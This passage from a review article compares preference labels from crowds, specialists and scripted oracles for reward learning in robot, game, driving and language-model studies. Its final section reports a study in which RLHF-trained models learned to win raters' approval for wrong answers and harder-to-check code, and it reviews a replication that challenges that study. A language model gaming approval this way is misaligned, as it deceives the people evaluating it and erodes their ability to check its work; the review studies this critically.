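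Showing the finished policies to a new group of people could help separate a difference in goals from poor judgment. If they preferred the stance learned from crowd labels to the one learned from oracle labels, the crowd and the benchmark had different goals. The opposite preference would mean that the crowd's labels had failed to teach what people wanted. Metcalf and colleagues scored the policies only on the benchmark's reward, so the cause of the largest gap, which was on standing, remains unknown.

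### Choosing labels by agreement

With fifty answers per pair, researchers can keep only the pairs on which people agree. This is an attractive way to clean the data because it doesn't require a true reward. Metcalf and colleagues tried it on the first round, scoring each pair's agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. If a share p of people choose one clip and the rest choose the other, the score is

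agreement = (√(2p² + 2(1 − p)²) − 1) / (√2 − 1)

The printed formula multiplies by √2 − 1, but it has to divide by √2 − 1 for a unanimous choice to score 1. A 70–30 split scores 0.19, and an 80–20 split scores 0.40. Most pairs in the first round scored below 0.40, so most lacked a four-to-one majority.

The researchers then trained policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs and the 100 pairs with the least agreement. These are the normalized returns after one round of labels:

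| Task | Least agreement | Random | Most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Walk | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Run | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Choosing the pairs with the most agreement made the policies worse at standing, much worse at walking, and slightly better at running, though the difference in running was within one standard deviation. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst policies on every task, so agreement carries some information.

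The random pairs probably did well because they were more varied. People agree most when one clip is obviously better, and the scoring seems to count a tie as no agreement, even if everybody called it a tie. Filtering by this score would keep the obvious choices and remove most of the ties. The reward model would then learn that standing is better than lying down, but get little evidence that two ways of lying down are equally bad. The contrast in the table is also weakened by overlap, since only 173 pairs were usable and the top and bottom groups shared 27 of them.

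Agreement was highest in the last rounds, just before the policies trained on those labels fell behind. A researcher who monitored only kappa would have thought the labels were improving. The clips also changed between rounds, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no support for treating high agreement as proof that a reward model is ready.

### One body and one algorithm

The experiment covers one robot body, three closely related tasks and one preference-learning method, taken from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The method first trains the reward model to represent how the robot's movements unfold, which the paper reports makes preference learning about ten times as efficient. A reward model without this training might respond differently to ties or mistakes.

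Metcalf and colleagues say that their results justify using oracle labels to develop preference-based methods and to test their parts. To do that, researchers need to know whether a method that does better with oracle labels also does better with human ones, and the study can't show this because it tested only one method. It does show that oracle results can overestimate the final policy's performance, by as much as 0.35 for standing.

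The labels were also unusually expensive because fifty people answered each query. With that many answers, careless individual mistakes mostly cancelled out. A project with a single non-expert per query would have more of these mistakes, and any misunderstanding that most people share would remain.

### Human teachers and a better starting point

Few studies compare preference-based methods using real people. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, cite the walker results as a reason to do so. They surveyed 45 studies from 2012 to 2024, excluding those on language models, and found that 22 had tested their methods on people other than the authors. About nine of those 22 (41%) had included non-experts. The count is approximate, because the survey lists RIME as having no human test, although five students used it to teach a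 robot to do backflips, and gives the walker study 50 participants instead of 2,033.

The paper's own method, SDP, starts training the reward model before anyone labels a clip. It records 50,000 steps of random behaviour, assumes they all deserve the lowest possible reward, and trains the model to predict that reward. The agent then practises briefly, so that people compare clips of new behaviour instead of the random behaviour that the model already scores low.

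Muslimani and Taylor asked 16 people to teach an agent to swing up a pole and balance it. Seven worked with a pendulum and gave 40 preferences per run, and twelve worked with a pole on a moving cart and gave 48. Three people did both. Each person taught one agent with SDP and another with PEBBLE, the method SDP had been added to. Participants watched examples of success and failure, practised with the interface, and received advice such as to prefer the clip where the pole swung higher.

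SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE in both tasks, either in final return or in average performance during training. Both algorithms learned from the same number of labels, given by people of the same background. When policies trained on human labels do poorly, the learning method can therefore be part of the reason.

The study can't show how close these policies came to the true-reward result, because it reports no normalized returns for the human-taught agents. In the cart task, SDP agents taught by participants with a computer science background had an average final return of 614 out of a possible 1,000, and those taught by the other participants averaged 649. With the same number of oracle labels, SDP reached 534. People seem to have done at least as well as the oracle, but the human-taught agents had larger networks and trained for 300,000 steps instead of 500,000, so the returns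 aren't directly comparable.

Twelve of the 16 participants also had a background in AI or machine learning, and only three came from outside computer science. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between the groups and take this as an encouraging sign that non-experts can use SDP. In the pendulum task, however, the average final return was 328 for participants from outside computer science and 642 for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is ±408 points, so the study is too small to tell whether expertise mattered.

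## Human labels on fixed datasets: specialists, crowds and oracles

In the walker experiment, the crowd and the oracle judged the same clips only in the first round. After that, each set of labels produced its own policy, and each policy produced its own clips. Offline training avoids this problem because the policy learns entirely from recorded behaviour:

1. Researchers take a dataset that records states and actions at every step, and set its rewards aside.
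2. They draw pairs of segments from the recording, and people or a program label them.
3. A reward model learns from the labels and scores every recorded step.
4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored recording. The policy acts in the simulator only when the researchers test it.

When the dataset is fixed, the labels don't affect which segments are compared, so specialists, crowd workers and an oracle can all judge the same pairs. Researchers can also reuse the labels with other reward models and algorithms.

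The drawback of a fixed dataset is that nobody sees or corrects the new policy's behaviour during training. In 2017, some agents that got all their Pong labels at the start learned to rally endlessly. Offline algorithms limit this danger by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. They need to do this even with the true reward, because an agent can't discover that it has overestimated an action's value without trying the action.

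Most of the recordings in these studies come from D4RL, a public benchmark. Its normalized score is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert policy. To see how much worse a policy does when trained on the labels, we have to compare its score with that of a policy trained offline on the true reward.

### Labels from people who know the tasks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled the segments themselves. They wanted clean labels from people who knew robotics and reinforcement learning, and left crowd workers to later research. They gave 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset, on clips of about three seconds. (They report spending at most ten minutes on some datasets with 500 pairs. That is 1.2 seconds per pair, so some of these figures are probably wrong.)

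Their main interest was the reward model. The usual model scores each step without regard to what came before, and gives every step equal weight. Theirs, a transformer, lets the reward at each step depend on the earlier steps in the segment. It also learns a weight for every step, and the weights add up to 1:

score of segment = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Suppose a four-legged robot earns a reward of 0.2 on each of four steps, then flips onto its back and gets −0.5. If all five steps have a weight of 0.2, the segment scores 0.06, which is slightly good. If the flip has a weight of 0.6 and the other steps 0.1 each, the segment scores −0.22. The weights only help the model fit the labels, and the policy trains on the rewards alone.

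The researchers tested three reward models on twelve datasets, with eight runs each. They trained all the policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline algorithm. The averages below combine normalized scores on eight D4RL datasets with success percentages on four robot-arm datasets. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 73.9.

| Reward model | Oracle labels | Specialists' labels |
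|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 61.1 | 51.8 |
| Network with memory (LSTM) | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 69.4 | 69.3 |

Replacing the oracle with people lowered scores by nine points with the plain network but, on average, not at all with the transformer. A likely reason is that the plain network assumes labelers add up rewards with equal weight, which describes the oracle exactly but people less well. The same human labels therefore look worse when a plain network learns from them.

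The gap between human and oracle labels varied widely around the average. With the transformer, human labels did much better than oracle labels on one of the two large-maze datasets (42.4 against 23.1) and much worse on the other (19.6 against 44.5). They also did better on the hopping robot's medium-expert dataset (69.0 against 39.1), but both figures have standard deviations of about 30. Oracle labels did better by five to ten points on the hopping and walking robots' replay datasets and on two of the robot-arm datasets. On the other five datasets, the difference was four points or less.

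Kim and colleagues also found that their labels often disagreed with the oracle's on every kind of task. In one pair from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must get through a maze, the researchers could see which way the robot was heading and chose correctly, while the oracle chose wrongly. In another pair, the oracle preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, although it was lying on its back. On a walking task, the oracle's label did not account for a fall. The researchers were judging where the behaviour would lead, much as the regret model assumes.

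The AntMaze examples are a little puzzling because the task's reward is zero except close to the goal. When both segments have zero reward, an oracle that follows this reward has no basis for preferring either one. The paper doesn't explain why the oracle preferred the robot closer to the goal. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the oracle choosing at random or following some other rule, rather than from a subtle difference in judgment.

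### A hundred crowd workers

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach with non-experts. They paid about 100 people, aged 18 to 45 and from a range of professions, to label clips for about 30 tasks. None of these people had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. Most datasets received 2,000 labels, and the clips of walking robots lasted four seconds.

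The workers had detailed instructions, which were close to a reward function written in words. They had to prefer a two-legged robot that was walking normally to one that was slipping or walking on one leg, even if the second had travelled farther. In the driving tasks, reaching the end of the road and avoiding collisions came first. On a straight road, a difference in average speed of more than 3 metres per second came next, followed by staying in the right lane. Researchers also labelled five examples per task and explained their reasoning.

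The paper mentions two rounds of filtering but describes only one rule for discarding labels. The researchers mixed in a small set of pairs that experts had already labelled, and threw out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked the work as it came in and rewrote task descriptions that people had misunderstood. They don't report the threshold or how many labels they removed.

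In a test on a left-turn driving task, experts labelled 300 segments, and five crowd workers labelled 100 each under three conditions. The first condition provided only the task description, the second added the worked examples, and the third added the filter. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. Because the filter removes people who disagree with experts, it is expected to raise agreement, so this figure shows that the researchers got the labels they wanted but not how those labels compare with the task's reward.

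### The crowd's scores, task by task

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels achieve "competitive performance" compared with carefully designed rewards. They tested 24 D4RL datasets with three offline algorithms, two kinds of reward model and three runs per result. IQL, the most consistent algorithm, produced policies that averaged 67.2 with the true reward, about 62 with oracle labels and about 60 with crowd labels. Most of the loss came from learning a reward from comparisons, and using crowd labels instead of oracle labels lowered the average by only about two more points.

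The loss varied greatly with the kind of data. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from a plain network and the second from a transformer similar to that of Kim and colleagues. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data include everything such a policy did while it was learning. The last two rows cover tasks for a simulated hand, with data from human demonstrations or imitations of them.

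| Datasets | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or all expert data (6) | 112.9 | 112.6 / 111.8 | 102.0 / 111.1 |
| Walking robots, medium (3) | 65.6 | 57.5 / 52.7 | 57.5 / 63.5 |
| Walking robots, replay (3) | 74.7 | 60.6 / 55.1 | 64.1 / 39.6 |
| AntMaze (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 / 57.5 | 55.9 / 56.1 |
| Twirling a pen (2) | 81.0 | 55.0 / 64.2 | 60.1 / 64.2 |
| Door and hammer (4) | 2.4 | 1.4 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.1 |

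"Competitive" fairly describes the results on the expert data and the mazes. The 102.0 is lower largely because of one hammer dataset, where the spread is so wide that one of the three runs probably failed. On the replay and pen datasets, learned rewards were clearly worse than the true reward, whoever gave the labels. The door and hammer datasets in the last row can't be used to compare labels, because no reward led to a working policy. Across all 24 datasets, crowd labels beat the true reward on only four with either reward model.

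The choice of reward model often mattered more than who gave the labels. On the hopper's replay data, policies trained with crowd labels scored 87.1 when the reward model was a plain network and 22.7 when it was a transformer. With a second algorithm, TD3BC, policies for the nine walking and running datasets averaged about 75 with oracle labels and 52 with crowd labels when the reward model was the plain network, and crowd labels did worse on all nine. With the transformer, oracle labels averaged 63 and crowd labels 72. With a third algorithm, CQL, every kind of learned reward averaged 50 to 56, while the true reward averaged 78.

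Some of the published figures are also unreliable. IQL and TD3BC have identical true-reward scores on all three walker datasets, including spreads that match to two decimal places. On the hopper's replay data, TD3BC with the true reward and IQL with oracle labels both score 64.42 ± 21.52. Two maze results from a separate experiment on 100 newly collected labels also match entries in the main tables exactly. Different experiments almost never produce such matches by chance, so someone probably copied numbers into the wrong places. The IQL averages are usable as a rough guide, but differences of a few points on single datasets are too unreliable to interpret.

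### Games and driving

For five Atari games, the crowd labelled 2,000 pairs per game from recordings of a partly trained agent. Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat oracle labels:

| Game | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
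| Q*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

The crowd's average is higher in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is much smaller than the spread between runs. Only Breakout shows a clear advantage, and even there the policy trained on crowd labels scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward. Breakout was also one of the games where contractors did clearly worse than the oracle in 2018, because they valued hitting the ball over scoring. This time people were told to prefer the clip that scored more. The policy also had to stay close to recorded play, which would make it harder to exploit a reward for hitting the ball.

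For the driving tasks, the researchers measured success (reaching the goal safely) instead of the reward. They had written the reward function by hand, with eight parts, and revised it several times. For example, it gives 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 40 for a collision. It also subtracts points for lane changes and time.

| Driving task | Hand-written reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
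|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Turning left | 53% | 52% | 70% |

The crowd labels average 71% and the hand-written reward 70%, but only because the crowd's 17-point gain on left turns offsets its losses of 9 and 5 points on the other tasks. In one left turn illustrated in the paper, the policy trained on the hand-written reward fails to slow down and hits the car in front, while the policy trained on crowd labels waits. The crowd was told to rank safety above speed without trading one off against the other, which might explain the difference. The researchers also tested their labelling procedure on the left turn, so its labels may have been better than usual.

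### Specialists and the crowd on the same recordings

Kim et al. and Yuan et al. used eight of the same D4RL datasets, the same offline algorithm and similar transformers. The two studies were not designed as a pair, but they allow a rare comparison of specialists' labels with a crowd's. Each study's true-reward score is in brackets.

| Dataset | Specialists' labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
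| AntMaze medium, play | 70.1 (73.9) | 65.3 (65.8) |
| AntMaze medium, diverse | 65.3 (68.1) | 64.9 (73.8) |
| AntMaze large, play | 42.4 (48.8) | 44.6 (42.0) |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 19.6 (44.4) | 29.7 (30.3) |
| Hopper, replay | 84.5 (83.1) | 22.7 (97.4) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 (73.6) | 111.4 (107.4) |
| Walker, replay | 71.3 (73.1) | 56.5 (82.2) |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 (107.8) | 109.1 (111.7) |

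On average, policies trained on specialists' labels fell 5.0 points short of the true reward, and policies trained on crowd labels fell 13.3 points short. But about 70% of the crowd's total shortfall comes from the hopper's replay data, where a plain network scored 87.1 with the same labels. With the plain network on all eight datasets, the crowd's average shortfall is 5.7 points, nearly the same as the specialists'.

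Each specialist label may still have been more useful for training. The specialists gave 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset on clips of 100 steps, while the crowd gave 2,000 on clips of 200 steps. The crowd also had filters and detailed rules that specialists had written. So the crowd that came close to the specialists was supervised and gave more labels, and nobody has tested whether an unsupervised crowd would come as close.

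The true-reward scores in brackets differ between the studies even though the data and the algorithm are the same. On the hopper's medium-expert data, they are 73.6 and 107.4. The specialists' score of 69.0 is 94% of the first but only 64% of the second, so the comparison depends on the baseline, as it did for Enduro in 2017.

### Do these datasets need good labels?

Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions, so a policy might score well because the recording is good, even if the learned reward is poor. IQL shows how this can happen. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions, and gives each one a weight of

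exp(β × advantage)

where the advantage is how much better the action looks, under the learned reward, than the state's usual value. If β is 3, an action with an advantage of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.82, and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.55. The policy therefore copies the better action about three times as strongly. If the reward is zero everywhere, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1. The policy then copies everything equally, and if the recording comes from an expert, the copy may be very good. A small gap between crowd labels and the true reward on such data would say very little about the crowd.

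Even a constant positive reward can train a robot to do something useful if episodes end when it falls, as in the standard hopper and walker tasks, because the robot collects more reward the longer it stays up.

Yuan and colleagues left out the expert recordings of Atari games because a policy could do well on them by imitation, without learning a reward. But they kept expert recordings for the robots, and learned rewards did best on those datasets. With IQL and the transformer, policies trained on crowd labels reached at least 95% of the true-reward score on all six datasets with expert data. On the three replay datasets, they reached 23%, 69% and 89%.

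When CQL was trained on expert recordings of the simulated hand's pen, door and hammer tasks, it scored about zero with the true reward and above 100 with every learned reward. The runs with the true reward probably failed for a technical reason, such as the scale of the rewards, since the crowd is unlikely to have understood these tasks that much better than the people who wrote the reward. With these runs included, CQL's average for the hand tasks is 42 with crowd labels and 2 with the true reward.

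The driving data have a similar weakness. For each task, 800 recordings came from an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time, so about 51% to 84% of each task's recorded drives reached the goal. The trained policies succeeded 52% to 85% of the time, so some of them may have done little more than match the agents they learned from.

### What ten labels can do

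Another test of a dataset is how few labels it needs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a plain reward model on only ten labels per dataset, nearly all from an oracle. Policies trained on it with IQL reached 94% of the true-reward score on the walker's medium-expert data and 85% on the hopper's, but 45% and 42% on the two replay datasets.

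Half of a medium-expert dataset comes from a partly trained agent, so copying all of it could produce a mediocre policy. But the reward model only has to distinguish expert from clumsy behaviour, and ten labels are apparently almost enough for that. Non-experts could probably see this difference too, so such data can't show whether they could also judge finer ones. Replay data contain a wider range of behaviour, so poor labels can do more harm.

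Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, uses the same ten labels to infer more. A video model pretrained on recordings of human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, and VOTP then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones by similarity. An unlabelled pair that resembles a labelled pair receives the same preference, or the opposite one if it resembles the pair in reverse order. The reward model learns from the ten original labels and the inferred labels that pass a confidence threshold.

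| Average over four datasets | Ten labels, plain | Ten labels, VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping (D4RL) | 65.3 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Robot arm (MetaWorld) | 31.0 | 67.6 | 71.0 |

The plain method needed about 1,000 labels to match the true reward on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 50 to 100 on D4RL. The researchers also trained a reference policy on oracle labels for the whole pool of pairs. They report its robot-arm average as 80.1, but its four scores average 73.1, so VOTP came closer to this reference than the reported average suggests.

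On the hopper's replay data, Luu and colleagues used human labels from Kim and colleagues because they found oracle labels ineffective there, even in large numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kim and colleagues, who scored higher on that dataset with oracle labels than with the human labels under all three reward models, for example 94.2 against 84.5 with the transformer. The two groups' training code or oracle probably differed.

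The most useful control would be a policy trained on a zero reward or by imitation alone. If it scored as high as the policy trained on crowd labels, the labels would have contributed nothing. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report such a control beside their human-label results. Luu and colleagues do in a test with a real robot arm, which learned from 50 demonstrations per task, half of them failures. Imitation alone lifted a banana in 2 of 10 trials and opened a drawer in 4 of 10. VOTP lifted the banana in 8 trials with 5 human labels and opened the drawer in 7 with 10 labels. Ten trials are few, but in the banana task at least, the labels seem to have helped the robot tell good demonstrations from bad.

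### Mixed preferences

A reward model that predicts labels better doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy on D4RL. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of fitting a reward model to 60 labels and choosing which pairs to ask about. In the main tests, the labels came from a program that chose between segments with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The methods differed in how well they predicted new labels, but policies trained on the learned rewards all performed similarly, level with those trained on the true reward or slightly below. This could mean that all five reward models were good enough, or that the recordings mattered more than the rewards.

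When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted those labels well. They attribute this to the crowd's mixed preferences, since their own method is designed to learn one person's preferences. Christiano and colleagues had suspected the same problem when they pooled their contractors' labels.

Labels would also be hard to predict if people made random mistakes or judged segments by something other than total reward. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each worker the same pairs twice. Workers who change their answers are making mistakes, but if each worker is consistent and they still disagree with each other, they probably want different things. Policies trained on the crowd's labels could still be good even if the labels are hard to predict, especially on recordings where the choice of reward makes so little difference.

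## Lay raters of language-model answers

In the game and robot experiments, a hidden reward function determined which policy was better. Most requests to a language model, such as one for tips before a first date, have no formula that can score the reply. The training loop changes little. The language model is the policy, a rater compares two answers to one request in each preference query, and the reward model gives each whole answer a single score.

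When the true reward is unavailable, researchers can evaluate lay raters' labels in two ways. They can count how often the raters agree with the researchers' own judgment or a specialist's. This resembles label match, except that the standard is an opinion. Or they can choose tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and score the trained model on both correctness and raters' approval.

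### Early figures on agreement

Lay raters' agreement with researchers was low in the first figures. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers working through the labelling company Scale picked the best of several texts. They agreed with the researchers 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. With more than two options, chance agreement is below 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with later ones. Still, the disagreement affected the trained model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the labellers thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly bad. The labellers liked summaries that copied from the source, and the model copied heavily.

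Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much more work into selecting and training their labellers. They hired contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies. New labellers first judged a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. They could then ask the researchers questions in a chat room, during office hours or occasionally on a video call. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities.

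After this training, labellers in one test agreed with researchers on 77% of the pairs (±2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points).

Two papers from 2022 studied general-purpose assistants instead of summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 40 contractors, who first had to pass a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected crowd workers for the quality and variety of their conversations with the AI. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter workers by agreement.

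| Work | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | contractors trained to match the researchers | 77% with researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | contractors who passed a screening test | 73% with each other |
| Bai and colleagues | crowd workers chosen for their writing | about 63% with researchers |

Differences between the tasks, as well as training and screening, may explain the higher figures. Even within the summary project, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. Researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on hard pairs to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Ouyang and colleagues' second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the first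 group.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) brought the idea of a scripted labeller to language models, with a framework that simulates human feedback.

### Random disagreement and shared taste

Agreement of 72% or 73% sounds low, but random disagreement does less harm than a taste that most raters share and the researchers don't.

Results from Stiennon and colleagues help to separate the two. Their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs that several people had judged, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three did so 77% of the time.

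Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that each labeller and each researcher finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.72 when p is 0.83. The majority of three labellers would be right 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78. The observed 77% is very close. If the labellers had shared a taste that the researchers lacked, the vote would have preserved it, and the majority would probably have gained less.

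The fit is rough because real pairs differ in difficulty. The researchers had also trained these labellers to share their preferences, so the result is weak evidence about untrained raters. But it suggests that lay raters with enough training can apply someone else's standard about as well as the people who set it.

Discarding doubtful labels did not help. The labellers' low-confidence answers were less useful than their confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out labellers with poor agreement brought no improvement either. Similarly, when Metcalf and colleagues kept only the simulated-walker pairs with the most agreement, two of three policies got worse.

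The labels were good enough to improve the summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the labels to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. However, the raters came from the same trained workforce as the labellers, so these results show improvement only by the labellers' own standard.

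### Crowd workers, specialists and AI judges

Researchers could test directly whether expertise matters by training one reward model on crowd labels and another on specialists' labels for the same answers, then comparing the resulting policies. Some recent work instead measures agreement among crowd workers, specialists and a language model.

For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 crowd workers from Prolific assessed 900 answers, with an average of 5.2 assessments per answer. The agreement coefficient α, which equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the other workers, and 0.58 between OpenAI's model o3 and the workers' average.

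The AI judge therefore predicted the crowd's average better than a typical member of the crowd did. This doesn't show that it judged better, because one person's score contains a lot of random variation, and a judge with less of it would track the average more closely even without deeper understanding. But when the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each answer.

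*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the stronger claim, based on earlier studies, that in many cases reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If that is right, a project with a good reward model gains little from ordinary crowd labels. But the claim depends on the standard used to judge raters. When specialists write the reference answers, lay raters lose points for having different preferences as well as for making mistakes, and on questions of taste a different preference is hardly an error.

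Chatbot users are another source of labels. They often know more about their own question than a hired rater does, but many click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes finding the attentive ones by showing each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who should choose it about half the time. A statistical model estimates each user's attentiveness from their history, and only the attentive users' labels go into training.

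Suppose attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time and careless ones 50%. A user who has chosen it in 14 of 20 comparisons is then about five times as likely to produce that record if attentive:

(0.7 / 0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3 / 0.5)⁶ ≈ 5.2

If a user picks the stronger model's answer in 28 of 40 comparisons, the likelihood ratio for a careful user over a careless one is about 27. A few dozen choices can therefore identify a careful user without a specialist checking any labels. But someone who reads every word and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would also fail this test, so the filter removes some real differences in taste along with the noise.

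### Approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the closest counterpart to the control experiments. In it, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on rewards that imitate human approval, then measured approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. The researchers used three different rewards:

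- **Reading, general.** A reward model learned from 38,716 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one.
- **Reading, task-specific.** A reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. Those people had no time limit.
- **Programming.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had judged programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, and this rule imitates them.

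New raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. All had passed a trial round that removed 10 of the 45 reading candidates and 10 of the 20 programming candidates. They earned more for correct verdicts, and had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They were more skilled than most of the crowds in the robot studies.

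| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the correctness of answers in any of the three settings. Raters approved more answers after training, and most of the additional approvals went to wrong answers. In the task-specific setting, the raters' error rate rose more than their approval rate, so they must also have rejected more correct answers.

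The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setting. That is enough to establish an increase of this size, but not to measure it precisely. Error rates rose for 71% of individual raters in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general reading setting and 90% in programming. The programming result is based on only ten programmers and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

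The raters worked at least as hard on the later answers. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so raters found them harder to read and relied on tests. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The later model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's. A reward for passing two easy tests would be enough to produce this result.

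Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models correspond to the policies trained on the true reward in the robot and Atari studies. Correctness rose, so the problem in the main experiment was the rewards, not the training algorithm. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, the reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so the model's arguments were often unconvincing and raters marked them "unsure".

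### Time limits and missing passages

Raters had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,750 words, which is too long to read carefully in that time. Even before training, they were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions, when guessing would have made them wrong on 50%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable raters, and more time might have reduced the effect. They reply that raters of commercial models often spend even less time, perhaps a minute.

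A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model in the reading task received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. They also found that the language model received only the beginning of the passage during training.

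Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model that answered the remaining 11.4% correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time, so correctness had little room to rise. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

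They then repaired the set-up. Both models received the whole passage, a newer language model that could handle long texts replaced the old one, and the model had to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original had stayed near 50%. (Their training curve starts lower, at 36%. That is worse than guessing, so some early answers presumably contained no valid choice.)

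With the new model and prompts but the full passages removed again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, and the older model or its prompts contributed to the earlier decline in accuracy.

This result is encouraging for lay preferences, because a reward model built from people's general preferences trained the policy to answer correctly once the reward model could compare an argument with the passage. Similarly, people could judge OpenAI's grasping robot properly only after the researchers made depth visible. However, this kind of reward model starts out as a language model that can already read, so the labels don't account for the whole result. Chandna and colleagues also didn't train a policy directly on correctness, so we don't know how close 72% comes to the best available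 result.

The replication covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would still accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. In programming, about a third of the task descriptions were cut short and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

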